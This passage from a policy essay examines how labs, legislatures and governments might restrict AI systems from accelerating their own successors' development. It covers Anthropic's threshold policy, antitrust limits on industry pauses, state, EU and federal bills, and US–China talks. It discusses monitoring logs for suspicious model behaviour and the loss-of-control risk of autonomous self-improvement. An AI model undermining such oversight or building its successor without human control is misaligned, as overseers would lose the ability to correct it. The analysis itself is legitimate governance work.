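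These views conflict less than they seem to, because METR's reviewers were assessing the situation in July, while Cotra was assessing the pace over the year to October. METR's main estimate of 1.9 has too wide a margin of error to settle the matter. Anthropic avoided this difficulty by relying on expectations, which its policy allows. That is sensible for a warning sign, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research has happened. But outsiders have little to check, because METR could not publish the forecasts it saw for future models, and Anthropic's filing omits the models' names and the size of the acceleration the company expects.

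### What crossing the threshold changed

Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met when it could have used an estimate just under two as an excuse to wait. However, the declaration doesn't oblige the company to keep any model out of AI research.

Under its policy, Anthropic must pursue ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It must log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It must test its models' alignment systematically and become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. It must also publish its findings, with at least one independent reviewer. None of these requirements is a waiting period, though the logs would be very useful to anyone enforcing one.

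The stricter measures appear only as recommendations for the whole industry. They include a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals and controls on internal use that even a chief executive could not get around. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic's policy requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. The policy doesn't require a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when many people would most want one. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, and the six-week training delay and 14-day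 wait it announced at the end of November went beyond what the policy requires.

Investors may make such gestures harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share-offering document as a business plan based on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve RSI. He concludes that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will pace its progress only if the industry does. However, a special class of shares leaves the founders largely in control, so other shareholders could complain about a slowdown but probably couldn't stop it. According to 杨, Anthropic also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control. That change would limit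 full RSI, and the company could adopt it without waiting for anyone.

### Why labs can't simply agree

The labs could agree to slow down together, so that none has to act alone and hope the others follow, but competition law may forbid it. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. European law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

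Unlike those carmakers, who were holding back an improvement in safety, the labs would be holding back a danger. But American courts are wary of the defence that limiting competition protects the public. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this, and held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry should take the argument to Congress. A shared safety standard would stand a better chance in court than an agreement only to limit the speed of development, because courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against the harm to competition.

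Labs can still lawfully slow down on their own and say so publicly, and they can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Anthropic's commitments to match careful competitors also seem lawful, since the company judges its rivals' safety for itself and makes no agreement with them.

Amodei asks democratic governments to work with the industry on the pace of AI. Their involvement would help with the legal problem. Congress could exempt a safety agreement from competition law. The government can also sponsor voluntary agreements among companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives the companies a defence in court, as it did for medical supplies during the pandemic. The Justice Department could also announce in advance that it did not intend to sue, but a customer or a smaller competitor still could.

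An exemption alone wouldn't make the agreement work. A lab that secretly used its newest model for research would gain an advantage over the others, and a lab that never signed could do the same openly. The signatories would need inspectors in every lab, and their only real penalty for cheating would be to end the agreement. A government can fine a company or shut off its model, and its rules can also cover companies that would rather not take part.

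### Laws already in force or on the books

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest existing law on internal use. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

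SB 53 doesn't limit internal use. It also defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident, so a lab doesn't have to report anything just because its research has become twice as fast. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than the value of the AI that two median OpenAI researchers would use in a year at October's rate.

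New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office to oversee them. Much like California's law, it addresses internal use through plans and reports.

The European Union can impose much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but its AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab could therefore argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model working on its successor. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. It asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and mentions the automation of AI research as a capability to consider. But signatories do not have to submit a full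 report on a model until it goes on the market.

The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. RSI is not one of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four. To cover RSI, a lab would have to treat faster AI research as a cause of one of these risks, most likely loss of control. It could reasonably conclude that a doubled pace of research had not yet caused any of them.

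None of these laws would have stopped any lab from using its best model for AI research in 2026. But the US government can act without them, as it did in June with its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which shows that the practical obstacles to restricting internal use are small once a government decides to do it.

### What Congress could add

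As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. The White House has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei describes as advocating steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. His own outline for legislation has five principles. The proposals differ a lot in whether they apply before release:

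| Proposal | Main content | Reaches internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if blocking a model also stops its maker from using it |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | No, the approval concerns release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside labs, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Yes |
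| White House Accord | Support for embedded evaluators | Yes, but only as encouragement |
| Amodei 1: risk assessment | Developers assess their models' risks | Mainly release |
| Amodei 2: testing and auditing | Outsiders test models and check the developer's claims | Depends on when the tests take place |
| Amodei 3: embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the lab | Yes |
| Amodei 4: speed limits | A waiting period before a new model may improve later ones | Yes |
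| Amodei 5: pacing the frontier | No training or use beyond set capability levels until safety catches up | Yes |

In June, five months before he proposed speed limits, Amodei had asked for much less. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers, one of which was automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the model's deployment. He compared this to how the US aviation regulator treats aircraft. The analogy works badly for RSI, because a model blocked from deployment could still help design its successor, which a grounded aircraft can't do. He thought stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to impose them before the danger warranted it.

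Congress works more slowly than that. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If AI progressed at twice its old pace, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. A short law that imposed a waiting period at once and left the details to a regulator would be cruder, but it would be in force during the years its supporters care about most.

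None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California could go further than Congress, and OpenAI would not get the single national framework it wants. A state could in principle forbid labs on its territory from using new models for AI research, but the labs could move the work to data centres outside the state. They could likewise avoid a federal rule by moving the work abroad.

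### Agreements between governments

An international agreement would address that weakness, but so far there is hardly any. Amodei notes that the United States and China set up a hotline for AI incidents in September. After further talks in November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said in its account that AI should be kept "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Taken literally, the Chinese wording rules out full RSI, since a system that builds its successor without human direction is not under human control. But partial RSI would still be allowed, and neither government has said how it would check compliance.

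A hotline between the United States and China would help after something had gone wrong, but to restrict internal use, each country would need to know what the other's labs were doing with models that nobody outside had seen. A compute cap would be the easiest rule to verify, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A waiting period would be among the hardest, because Chinese or neutral inspectors would have to read the usage logs of American labs.

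The terms would be difficult too. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips. China could see this as an offer to make its disadvantage permanent. American officials could reply that they have no reason to give up a lead of several months for a promise they can't verify. A smaller deal might avoid this problem. For example, both countries could bar their labs from running AI research without human approval of each new model. Neither side would have to give up chips, and both have already endorsed human control in principle.

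Anthropic recommends that countries at least harmonise their standards of evidence, so that labs don't face one definition of a safe model in the United States and a weaker one elsewhere. Governments could do this without trusting each other's inspectors. But it would help mostly among allies, so it does little to answer the usual objection to restraint, which is about rivals.

### Whether restraint hands over the lead

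People who oppose limits often say that a lab or country that holds back will lose its lead. How quickly it would lose that lead depends on the size of the lead and the strength of the restriction.

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in hacking in October. Both compare models that outsiders can use. Counting the American labs' unreleased models would widen the gap, perhaps by two months or more, but Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too.

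Suppose a rival is three months behind and keeps progressing at the pace the leader had before the restriction. A leader that stopped completely would lose its lead in three months, and one that lost 70 percent of its research speed would lose it in a little over four months. But under roughly present conditions, a 90-day wait slows research by about 9 percent, so the lead would last almost three years. With a six-month lead, all these times double.

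The claim is right about a unilateral halt but mostly wrong about a mild restriction, though a mild restriction would also bring little delay. Followers who depend on copying would take longer to catch up than this arithmetic suggests, which is why the AI Futures Project's estimate for China was about a year. Any one American lab's more immediate rivals are the other American labs, which are closer behind, and a federal law could bind them.

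Open-weight models would limit what a restriction could achieve, because any lab can download them for research and nobody can recall them. If American labs had to wait six months before using their own new models, a Chinese open-weight model that trailed by only three to five months could be the best one available to them. They would switch to it, and waiting beyond those three to five months would achieve very little. A longer wait would have to cover other developers' models too, including those a lab has already downloaded. American law could require this of American labs, but labs elsewhere would still be free to use the Chinese model.

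### Pause, pacing or neither

Some people think it hardly matters who leads. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that governments should agree to stop its development worldwide. Mowshowitz is less certain, but after METR's assessment he wrote that full RSI within a year or so would probably go very badly, and that people could stop the labs or the labs could choose to stop.

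Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He wants to slow development enough to get through a dangerous period. He and supporters of a pause therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone knows how to make such systems safe, and whether a few extra months would be enough to find out. The disagreement is also partly political, because a worldwide halt needs China's consent from the beginning, while Congress could start controlling the pace of American labs during talks.

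Others want neither. Jeremy Howard, for example, would open RSI to as many people as possible, because he fears concentration of power more than speed. A more traditional objection is that regulators don't know enough to write good rules. Amodei gave this as a reason for supporting only transparency laws in 2023 and 2024, when early rules might have imposed pointless costs and missed the real dangers. That objection is weaker now that labs publish thresholds and evaluators measure progress against them, but Anthropic had trouble defining its own threshold, which suggests that a regulator would struggle too.

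Delay also hurts patients and others who would benefit from better AI, and Amodei expects AI to bring large medical advances. The amount of harm depends on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to AI research would let doctors and biologists use a new model from the day of its release, and a compute cap could even free chips for them. Either rule would set medical work back only by making later models arrive late. A full pause would do more harm, because patients and doctors would have to wait for better models until it ended.
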